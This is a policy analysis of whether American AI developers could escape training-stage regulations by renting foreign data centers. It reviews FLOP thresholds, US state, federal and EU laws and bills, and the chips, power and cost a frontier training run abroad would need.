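# Moving large AI training runs to foreign data centers to avoid training-stage rules

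## How rules can apply to training, and what moving a run abroad means

Companies first train an advanced AI model, which takes weeks or months of computation, and then deploy it by selling access to it, publishing it or using it themselves. Most product regulation applies to sale and use, but some AI laws and many proposals apply earlier, when a developer trains a model or prepares to, even if no one ever releases it. These are *training-stage rules*. A developer can train a model in any country with enough chips and electricity, so it could try to escape a training-stage rule by *offshoring*, which means running the computation in a data center abroad while its company, staff and customers stay where they are. The *home country* is the one whose rule the developer would avoid, and the *host country* is the one where the data center is located.

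### Training runs and rented clusters

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer repeatedly passes data through the model and adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. The whole computation is a *training run*. Its size is the total number of arithmetic operations, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which has a rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9×10²⁰ FLOP in a week.

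Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists the training of xAI's model Grok 4 as the largest publicly known run, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. On A100s at full rated speed, that would take about 2.6 million chip-weeks, or 200,000 chips for three months. (Real clusters run below their rated speed, and newer chips are several times faster.) A developer with few chips can't make up the difference just by training for longer, because Epoch AI sees economic reasons to expect that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, and a nine-month run would still take nearly 70,000 A100s. The chips also have to exchange data throughout the run, so developers usually put them in one cluster inside a large data center. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the largest such site. Epoch AI expected it to reach the computing power of about 1.1 million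 H100s, the A100's successor, in mid-2026.

The company that trains a model often does not own the cluster. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this renting to the upfront cost of building and to economies of scale. Even competitors rent to each other. For example, Epoch AI lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, which SpaceX's AI division owns. It also lists OpenAI as the user of Stargate UAE, a site under construction that belongs to the Emirati company G42. A supercomputer's location therefore does not determine who uses it, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out.

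Renting makes offshoring simpler, because the developer needs only a contract and a network connection, not its own building or chips abroad. It also involves a cloud provider, which knows a good deal about the run. Providers bill for chips by the hour, so they can easily add up a customer's total FLOP, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes.

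### How FLOP thresholds work

A regulator applying a rule at training has to decide which runs it covers before anyone knows what the resulting model can do. Regulators usually do this by setting a threshold for training compute, measured in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to notify the US government of runs above 10²⁶ FLOP.

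Heim and Koessler support using training compute as a measure because it tends to rise with a model's capabilities and is easy to calculate. A developer can also estimate it before the run starts, which is not possible with capability test results or the number of users. But they consider compute a crude proxy for risk, so they think regulators should use it only to choose which models to examine more closely, and then use evaluations to determine what the developer has to do. A rule that stops a run because of its FLOP count alone goes further than that, though they would accept precautionary measures on that basis if the regulator could lift them once they proved unnecessary.

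Which computation counts toward a model's training total is open to dispute. The AI Act's recitals include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the first and longest phase, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute when they wrote. That reason is weaker for a model that goes through long reinforcement learning after pre-training. The EU, the US and the UK have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none has an independent technical means of checking them. Offshoring makes checking harder, since a regulator can send inspectors to a data center in its own country but needs the host government's consent to inspect one abroad.

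A fixed compute threshold also covers more models each year. Sastry, Heim and colleagues knew of no public model above 10²⁶ FLOP when they published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2024. xAI's Grok-3 passed that level a year later, and Epoch AI projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

Proposed international agreements would do much more than require notification. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which name thresholds. Two of the four would prohibit runs above 10²⁷ FLOP and require a license or monitoring for those above 10²⁵. The other two would set the prohibition lower, at 10²⁵ and 10²⁴ FLOP.

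### Why some duties begin before release

Sastry and colleagues expect any regime for advanced AI to include rules on deployment, but they argue that such rules cannot prevent the worst harms by themselves. One reason is that once the weights exist, a criminal group or a foreign state can steal them by hacking or through an insider, even if the developer never releases the model. Running a stolen copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so a regulator would have trouble finding it.

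Another reason is that a company can use a model internally without selling it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organization that developed it. They expect companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, especially to automate AI research, and perhaps never to release some of them. A duty that begins with sale would never apply to those models. Existing law may cover more internal use than it appears to. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 enacted and proposed legal texts from the US and the EU, and in most of them "deploy" could cover more than public or commercial release. In practice, outside oversight remains limited, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*.

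These reasons support somewhat different rules. Internal use justifies a duty that begins before release, but a legislature could start that duty when the company first uses the model, after training has finished. The risk of theft is a better argument for regulating the training run itself, because weights can be stolen during training. So is the possibility that a model behaves dangerously during training, which no test before release would catch.

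### Affirmative safety

Training-stage rules vary greatly in what they require. A duty to notify involves some paperwork. Under affirmative safety, a developer must show that a model is acceptably safe before going ahead, instead of a regulator having to show that it is dangerous. The paper *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) applies this principle to both developing and deploying high-risk systems. The regulator names categories of risk and sets a ceiling for each, and the developer must present evidence that it stays below them. The paper's illustrative ceiling for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons is 1 in 100,000. It draws on nuclear regulation, where a reactor's design must show an expected frequency of core damage below once in 10,000 years.

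The case for shifting the burden of proof rests largely on who has the information. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes the argument from Judge Weeramantry, who reasoned in his dissent in the 1995 *Nuclear Tests* proceedings that the party causing a danger may have most of the knowledge about it. But the paper calls for developers to understand the threat from their products before putting them on the market, which comes after training. The "safety case", a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm, also applies after training, since *Safety Cases* (2024) ties it to deployment in a particular setting.

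The burden is much harder to meet before training starts, because the best evidence does not exist yet. Wasil and colleagues propose that regulators examine a model's outputs, its internal workings, the training process and the company's security and safety practices. Before training, the model has no weights, so nobody can test its outputs or inspect its workings. A developer can offer its plans, its record and results from smaller models, but a cautious regulator could reasonably find these insufficient.

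A burden of proof before training is the type of rule most exposed to offshoring. A developer that cannot meet the standard cannot lawfully train at home, and one that expects to meet it may still lose months to the review while its competitors train. A developer would have much less reason to move a run abroad to avoid filing a notification. Rules on release are harder to avoid by moving, because the developer still needs to reach customers in the home country. Training doesn't depend on access to customers, so a developer can train abroad and copy the weights home after the step that needed approval is over.

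*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports a warning from OpenAI that "regulatory arbitrage" will drive AI development to places with minimal oversight. A company has an interest in saying this to a government that is considering regulation, and the warning is not evidence that anyone has moved a training run. But some supporters of oversight share the worry. Heim and colleagues, who want cloud providers to help enforce AI rules, write that their scheme will succeed only if many countries adopt it, because AI activity could otherwise move to countries with looser rules.

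### Four connections between a government and a run

A government needs some legal link to a training run before it can regulate the run. The four candidates are where the computation happens, who the developer is, whose chips or data center the developer uses, and where people sell or use the model.

Location is the most familiar basis for applying a rule to training. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* that under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate conduct that occurs within its territory or has substantial effects there, and that governments commonly rely on this principle for data centers. They cite an estimate that 54% of the world's compute is in the United States. When a training run moves abroad, the home country can no longer regulate it on the basis of where the computation happens. The host country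 can, but it may have no training-stage rule and little interest in enforcing another country's.

A developer keeps its nationality when it moves a training run abroad, and the nationality principle allows a state to regulate what its citizens and companies do in other countries. States invoke this principle less often than territory. Whether a particular statute applies to nationals abroad depends on its wording, and a developer might try to avoid one that does by training through a foreign subsidiary.

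Governments can also apply rules indirectly, through suppliers. Richardson and colleagues call data center operators "jurisdictional hooks", because a government can give orders to an operator from its own country about a facility in another. In their dataset of 775 projects outside the United States, with data up to 2024, American companies operated 48% by investment value. The true share could be much higher, because no operator could be identified for another 36%. Governments can also put conditions on the export of chips. According to Sastry and colleagues, the American company Nvidia has over 90% of the market for designing data center GPUs, the chips most used for AI.

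The last way rules can reach training abroad is through the market where the model is sold. The AI Act already applies to a general-purpose model developed outside the EU once a provider places it on the EU market, according to *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024). A European Parliament report would also bar models from that market if their training abroad did not respect EU copyright rules, but *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) stresses that the report has no legal force. For countries without a leading developer of their own, the market is one of the few sources of influence they have, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). However, *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that such domestic rules bind a foreign provider only when it sells into the territory or operates there. A developer that keeps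 a model for its own use abroad may never meet that condition, even though internal use was one of the reasons for regulating before release.

Several governments can have a link to the same training run, but a link only lets a government claim authority over it. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a government can control the run depends on enforcement power, company cooperation and existing international agreements.

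### An American developer with a data center abroad

Suppose US law required approval for any training run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP or more, and the regulator approved a run only after the developer had shown that the model would be acceptably safe. A developer with its headquarters, staff and many of its customers in the United States doubts that it could show this. It therefore rents a data center in the Gulf or Southeast Asia, trains the model there remotely and copies the weights back to the United States.

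The rule is hypothetical and far stricter than the notification that Executive Order 14110 required, but it is not outlandish. The figure equals Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. Of the four proposals with thresholds in *How to Catch a GPU*, two would require a license or monitoring for a run of that size, and the other two would ban it.

Chinese companies also rent data centers abroad, but they do so to use chips they can't buy. Since October 2022, the United States has prohibited the sale of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organizations, and renting the chips in another country is a way around the ban. To a data center, these companies can look much like customers avoiding training rules, but their legal position is very different.

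| | American developer avoiding approval | Chinese developer avoiding chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| What it cannot get at home | Permission to train | The chips |
| Whose rule it avoids | Its own government's | A foreign government's |
| Whether US law lets it buy the chips | Yes | No |
| Whether it is subject to US law by nationality | Yes | No |

The United States built most of its existing tools with Chinese developers in mind. Executive Order 14110, for example, told American cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, an idea that Sastry and colleagues trace to proposals for closing a gap in the chip controls. An American customer would have passed that check easily. But an American developer, unlike a Chinese one, has its executives, bank accounts and much of its revenue in the country whose rule it is avoiding.

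## Which legal duties begin at training, and whether a foreign run escapes them

The approval rule in the example of the American developer is hypothetical. Existing laws and bills mostly require less, and they start to apply at different stages. Each has a trigger, the event that brings a developer under the law, and duties that follow. In several American laws the trigger is the start of training, but most of the duties concern publication, release or internal use.

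A legislature might impose training-stage duties on anyone who trains a large model, anyone who trains one inside its territory, or anyone who offers one to its residents. Moving a run abroad helps the developer avoid those duties only under the second wording.

### Two earlier American attempts

Executive Order 14110 required companies that were developing, or planned to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to report to the federal government on their training plans, their protection of the weights and their safety test results. They did not need permission to train. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports regular. The rule applied to companies based on their nationality and included their foreign branches, so an American developer would probably have had to report a run on a rented cluster abroad. President Trump revoked the order in January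 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Before starting to train one, a developer would have had to write a safety and security protocol, protect the model against theft and build the ability to shut it down completely. No regulator would have had to approve these preparations. The bill defined a covered model without reference to where the computers were. It also calculated the cost of training from the average market price of cloud compute, so a developer could not have got below $100 million by finding an unusually cheap cluster abroad.

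Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. California enacted SB 53 a year later without the earlier bill's pre-training safety requirements, as the law firm ZwillGen points out.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to "frontier developers". The law defines these as developers that have "trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" (quoted by the law firm DLA Piper, 2025), meaning a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law therefore covers a company once it starts a run intended to pass that threshold, before it has anything to release. Because the definition includes past training and does not mention location, a company that has already trained one such model is still a frontier developer wherever it trains the next.

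Most of the duties begin after training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the California law's duties as disclosure and transparency obligations. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting their affiliates, must also publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks and protect their weights. Every three months, these larger developers must send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. That last duty applies to a model that the developer trains abroad and never sells.

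The framework is the closest thing in SB 53 to a duty before training. A large developer already has one in place when it begins its next run, and California can fine the developer up to $1 million per violation for not following it. If the developer promised in its framework to test models at intervals during training, the promise would apply whether the run was in Abu Dhabi or Oregon. But the developer writes these promises itself, so if it found them burdensome, it could revise the framework and publish a justification, which is much cheaper than moving a training run to another country.

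Training a model through a foreign subsidiary would make SB 53 harder to apply. Affiliates' revenue counts toward whether a developer is large under the law, but the frontier developer is the entity that trained the model. If a new Emirati subsidiary trained the model with its own staff, the parent could argue that only the subsidiary owed reports on it, and California might have no power over a company without a presence in the state. The argument is weak in the previous section's example, where the American company trains the model itself and only rents the machines. It also weakens once the parent starts using or selling the model in California.

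New York and Illinois have enacted similar laws, but neither takes effect until January 1, 2027. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, covers the same developers as SB 53 and imposes largely the same duties. It requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. The version the legislature first passed, in 2025, applied only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. A model trained abroad would meet that test as soon as the developer offered it to New Yorkers.

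Illinois' SB 315 adds a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028, that checks whether the developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. From January 2027, a large developer must also file a disclosure statement with the state before it operates a frontier model there. This duty depends on where the model operates, and training a model in the Gulf or in Texas doesn't count as operating it in Illinois.

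### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has a lower threshold and an earlier duty. A company that provides a general-purpose model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model's training compute reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan and reserve compute long in advance, so they will often know before training ends, and sometimes before it begins. They do not need the Commission's permission to continue training.

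The provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed a code of practice that sets out how to do this and requires them to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before placing it on the EU market. Meta declined to sign and must show compliance another way. The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market.

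The EU duties apply to developers that offer their models on the EU market, wherever the training takes place. An American developer that wants European customers has the same duties whether it trains in Malaysia or Tennessee.

The law is less clear when the developer has not decided whether to sell in Europe. The duty to notify can fall due during training, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could argue that it has nothing to notify until it plans a European release. If it keeps the model for internal use in the United States, the Act probably never applies, but the same would be true if it had trained the model at home, so moving the run gives it no advantage.

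### The FRONTIER Act

Federal law imposes no comparable duty. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. According to ML Strategies, a government-relations firm, the order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting for developing AI models.

Bills in Congress would go further. One is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which a bipartisan group of six representatives sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's legislation tracker page, *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill's trigger resembles California's. It would cover an "entity operating in interstate or foreign commerce" that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement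 learning.

One of its duties is in practice a registration requirement, though it resembles a license to train. A large developer, meaning one with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. The statement lists the company's identity, addresses, main owners and contacts, and includes nothing about the model or its safety. A company that trained without one would owe $10,000 a day, or $900,000 over a 90-day run, which is trivial compared with the cost of the run.

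The emergency order is a much stronger power that would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk in terms of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons assistance, autonomous crime or cyberattacks, or a model evading human control. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days with possible renewals. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over the same 90-day run, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

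At a hearing on a provisional order, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order. Affirmative safety would instead require the developer to show that its system is safe. Placing the burden on the Secretary would make the power hard to use before training starts, when there is no model to draw evidence from.

The bill has no clause on where training takes place, but parts of it would make offshoring harder. An emergency order would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone else who knows of the order and works with the developer on the suspended activity, which could include a foreign data center operator. Unless the Secretary chose otherwise, the order would also cover later models trained substantially on the suspended model's weights or outputs, so the developer could not lawfully take a copy abroad and continue training it.

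The bill's wording leaves some gaps. Its definition of an affiliate covers only control "through an intermediary", so read literally, it omits a subsidiary that the developer owns directly, presumably by mistake. The bill also defines a foundation model as one "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", so a developer could argue that a model still in training abroad does not qualify. That argument would fail once the developer brought the weights home and used them in its business.

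A more general obstacle is the Supreme Court's presumption that a federal law applies only to conduct inside the United States unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. The Court held in 2010 that a general reference to foreign commerce is not clear enough, so the FRONTIER Act's references to foreign commerce might not extend it to a run abroad. The government could reasonably reply that courts can still apply a domestic statute when the conduct it focuses on happened in the United States. That reply works well for an American company's failure to file a form in Washington and less well for an order to stop computation in Abu Dhabi, although the government could point to the executives and engineers directing the run from California.

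Congress can remove doubt about whether a law applies abroad by stating in the statute whether it does. After the Supreme Court held in 1991 that a ban on employment discrimination did not protect Americans working abroad for American companies, Congress amended the law that year to cover them. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could similarly write the Act to cover training by American companies and the subsidiaries they control, wherever the computers are.

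The bill would make emergency orders the only federal means of restricting a developer's work on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department apparently could not use chip export rules against a foreign run on that ground, unless Congress expressly linked those rules to the emergency power. The bill would also prevent states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of this restriction on states.

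The bill began as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The same sponsors released that proposal in June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft. Mollenkamp, a reporter for CQ-Roll Call, says the draft would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists "frontier developer" and "frontier model" among the draft's defined terms, so applying the draft to foreign training would probably raise the same wording problems.

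### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill most like the hypothetical approval rule, numbered H.R. 10538 in the House. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, defined partly as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would also pause work on "advanced" AI, which covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The run in the example is 50 times that size. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Any company building or selling advanced AI would then need a charter from the department.

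Companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department could change the definition of advanced AI over time and would have complete access to companies' digital and physical infrastructure, including data centers.

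Whether an American company could train abroad during the pause is uncertain. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's early summary of their proposal, describes penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". An American company that rented a foreign cluster to keep training through the pause would be an obvious target for these penalties.

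The company's lawyers would reply that a company circumvents a prohibition only if the prohibition covers what it is doing. If the pause applied only to work in the United States, training in Malaysia would arguably be lawful. The summary does not specify whether the pause is limited in this way. It proposes to prevent superintelligence in the rest of the world through international agreements, allied coordination and export controls. Those would be the natural tools for dealing with foreign developers, but the proposal includes little about American developers abroad. Even if the pause did cover American companies everywhere, the department would need the host government's cooperation to inspect a foreign data center.

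Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-majority Congress. By November, after Democrats had won the midterm elections, Wilkins found that it was gaining support, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would back it. Any bill that the current Congress does not pass lapses in early January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce both this bill and the FRONTIER Act.

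### Applying each law to the example

The table shows how each law and bill would apply to the American developer from the previous section and its run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, assuming the developer is large enough for each law's main duties to apply.

| Law or bill | Status, early December 2026 | Duty at or before training | Effect of moving the run abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Revoked January 2025 | Report training plans | Probably none; the proposed rule covered American companies' foreign branches |
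| California SB 1047 | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocol, security and shutdown ability | None in the definition of a covered model |
| California SB 53 | In force | Follow the developer's own published framework | None in law; harder to check |
| New York RAISE Act | In effect from January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Little or none if New Yorkers can use the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | In effect from January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 | Similar to SB 53 | Little or none; registration depends on operating in Illinois |
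| EU AI Act | In force | Notify the Commission above 10²⁵ FLOP | None; the duty depends on the EU market |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees when last recorded | Register; obey any emergency order | Uncertain, because the bill has no clear clause on conduct abroad |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Probably similar to the FRONTIER Act | Probably the same uncertainty |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Introduced | Stop during the pause; then obtain a charter and submit plans | Uncertain; depends on whether the pause covers work abroad |

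Moving the computers to another country does not remove any duty now in force. A developer can stay outside the AI Act by keeping its model off the European market, whether it trains the model in Texas or abroad. The clearest legal escape would be to have a separate foreign company train the model, but even that might fail once the American parent began to use it.

Moving a training run abroad would make enforcement harder. California relies heavily on the developer's own account of what it is doing, and an investigator who doubted that account would need longer to obtain records or examine machines in a foreign data center. The people running the training would be easier to reach, because in the example they stay in the United States and work on the cluster remotely. SB 53 protects California-based employees who report a violation or a serious danger. If the developer also moved its research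 team abroad, those people would no longer be protected, and the state would lose one of its better chances of learning about a violation.

Very few binding duties apply before training. Of these laws, only SB 53 and the AI Act are in force. The AI Act's notification requirement is the only duty that a particular run can trigger when it is about to start or is under way, though SB 53 also requires developers to do what they have promised in their own frameworks. Neither law requires permission to train or proof beforehand that the model will be safe. An American developer would therefore avoid almost nothing by moving a run abroad today. It would have a strong legal reason to move only if Congress passed an approval rule or a pause that did not cover foreign training.

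## The cost and feasibility of training a frontier model abroad

Suppose Congress passed an approval rule that did not cover foreign training. To avoid the rule, the developer in the example would need a data center abroad that could finish a run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP within a few months. A leading developer could easily pay for this. Finding enough available chips would be harder, and the developer would have to trust a foreign site with its most valuable model.

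### Chips, power and cost

The number of chips the run needs follows from a short formula:

chips = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

Utilization is the share of a chip's rated peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9×10¹⁴ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilization, it performs about 4×10¹⁴ useful operations per second, or 3.1×10²¹ over 90 days. The developer would therefore need about 160,000 H100s for 90 days.

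Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists 1,275 watts for an H100 and its share of the server, and adds 14% for other computing equipment. At that rate, the cluster would need about 230 megawatts before cooling. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October 2026, an index of actual rentals stood at $2.74 per H100-hour and the median advertised price was $3.53. The run would take about 350 million chip-hours, which would cost $0.95 billion at the index price and $1.2 billion at the advertised price.

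Newer chips need less power and cost less for the same work. Epoch AI counts one Nvidia GB200 as 2.53 H100s, so about 64,000 GB200s could do the run on 130 megawatts. In June 2026, the Chinese financial news site 中财网 reported in *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* that the closely related B200 rented for $5.10 an hour, up from $2.63. Even at the higher price, the run would cost about $0.7 billion.

A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP is probably no longer at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If that trend continued, the largest runs of mid-2026 used about 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP, though no developer has confirmed a run of that size. The table gives the requirements for both sizes, assuming a 90-day run at 40% utilization.

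| | 5×10²⁶ FLOP on H100s | 5×10²⁶ FLOP on GB200s | 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP on GB200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 160,000 | 64,000 | 320,000 |
| Power before cooling | 230 MW | 130 MW | 660 MW |
| Chip-hours | 350 million | 140 million | 690 million |
| Price per chip-hour | $2.74 | $5.10 | $5.10 |
| Rental cost | $0.95 billion | $0.7 billion | $3.5 billion |

Utilization is the most uncertain input. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses the same formula to estimate the cost of Chinese models. It assumes 15–35% utilization for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, and much lower utilization for reinforcement learning. At 20% utilization, every figure in the table except the price per hour would double. Training in 8-bit arithmetic lowers costs because it doubles the H100's peak speed. A longer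 run would need fewer chips at once but about the same number of chip-hours.

These are small sums for the companies that a threshold of 5×10²⁶ FLOP would cover. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, has committed to spending about $50 billion in 2026. The developer would also pay for the run if it stayed at home, so the cost of moving is only the difference in price. If foreign compute cost 30% more, the developer would pay an extra $200–300 million for the smaller run, or about two days of OpenAI's planned spending for 2026.

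### The largest clusters abroad

The United States had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in 2025, according to Human Progress's summary of *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. That is well above the 54% that Richardson and colleagues cite as an estimate for all compute. Much of the rest is in China, where an American developer probably could not train a frontier model.

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. It expresses capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same combined speed. The largest site it has found outside the United States is in the Malaysian state of Johor, next to Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts the site at 584,000 H100 equivalents and 473 megawatts in October 2026. About half of that capacity is inferred, because four of the buildings still looked unfinished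 in April and Epoch AI assumed they would need six months to reach full capacity.

Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi is the main foreign site meant for an American developer. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* listed no operating capacity there on November 18, 2026, but projected 200 megawatts for December, with computing power equal to 253,000 Nvidia H100 chips. It also projected one gigawatt, with the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, for early 2028.

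The next table shows how long the run would take at each of four foreign sites if the developer had the whole site to itself, again assuming 40% utilization.

| Site | H100 equivalents | Owner and user of the chips | Days for 5×10²⁶ FLOP | Days for 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 584,000 | Unknown | 25 | 125 |
| Stargate UAE, first phase | 253,000 (projected for December 2026) | G42 (likely); OpenAI | 57 | 290 |
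| Oracle Batam, Indonesia | 84,000 | Oracle; user unknown | 170 | 860 |
| Start Campus Sines, Portugal | 32,000 | Nscale; Microsoft | 450 | 2,300 |

Nusajaya and the first phase of Stargate UAE could complete the example run within the practical limit of about nine months, and possibly Batam could too. Only Nusajaya could complete a run five times as large in that time. The Portuguese site is now too small for either run, but Epoch AI expects it to reach 470,000 H100 equivalents in late 2027, enough to complete the smaller run in about a month.

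American sites are considerably larger. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2 at 1,475,000 H100 equivalents and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 1,019,000. A developer that trained abroad in late 2026 would probably have a smaller or slower run than its competitors at home. The gap could persist, because even the completed UAE site could perform only about 6×10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days. If the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would pass that level in early 2027. The developer could still use the site to escape a rule with a fixed threshold of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, because a run can exceed that threshold without matching the largest in the world.

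These estimates could be too high or too low. In *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. On the same page, it cautions that a data center may divide its chips among several users, and that the buildings at one site do not always share a fast network. On the other hand, Epoch AI estimates that its database covers only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (plausible range 30% to 79%), so there may be large foreign clusters it has missed. Spreading a run over several sites would also make offshoring more feasible, because a developer could combine mid-sized clusters instead of finding one large one. *Data Centers 2026* describes training across campuses as a growing focus for the industry.

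### Finding free chips or building a new site

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta together probably used less than half. A developer could in principle rent many of the chips that now do other work, but those chips already have customers.

GPUs were very hard to rent in 2026. According to a research note described by 中财网, no on-demand capacity was left for any type of GPU, and the wait for an order of 1,000 was 12 to 15 months. The developer in the example would need 64,000. Rising prices also suggest a shortage. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, according to the same note. The cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chips by 17–21% on October 1 (Scott, 2026, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute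 Prices By Up To 21%*).

Owners rarely build clusters of this size without a customer in mind. According to a policy brief by interface, a European technology-policy think tank, operators of large clusters usually either sign up an anchor customer, often a frontier AI lab, or rent smaller amounts of capacity to many clients. The think tank doubts that Europe has enough frontier labs to fill the very large clusters its governments want. The operator of a European cluster with spare capacity might welcome an American developer, but investors may never build such a cluster unless a developer commits to it first.

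A developer with money and good connections could get around the shortage by taking over another customer's contract at a higher price. It could also trade chips it has reserved in the United States for chips abroad. Many customers use chips to run finished models, and they care less about location than a developer escaping a training rule does. A cloud company with sites in several countries could move some of their work from Malaysia, for example, to the developer's chips in the United States, and give the developer the chips this frees. The swap would work only if the foreign site had enough chips on one fast network.

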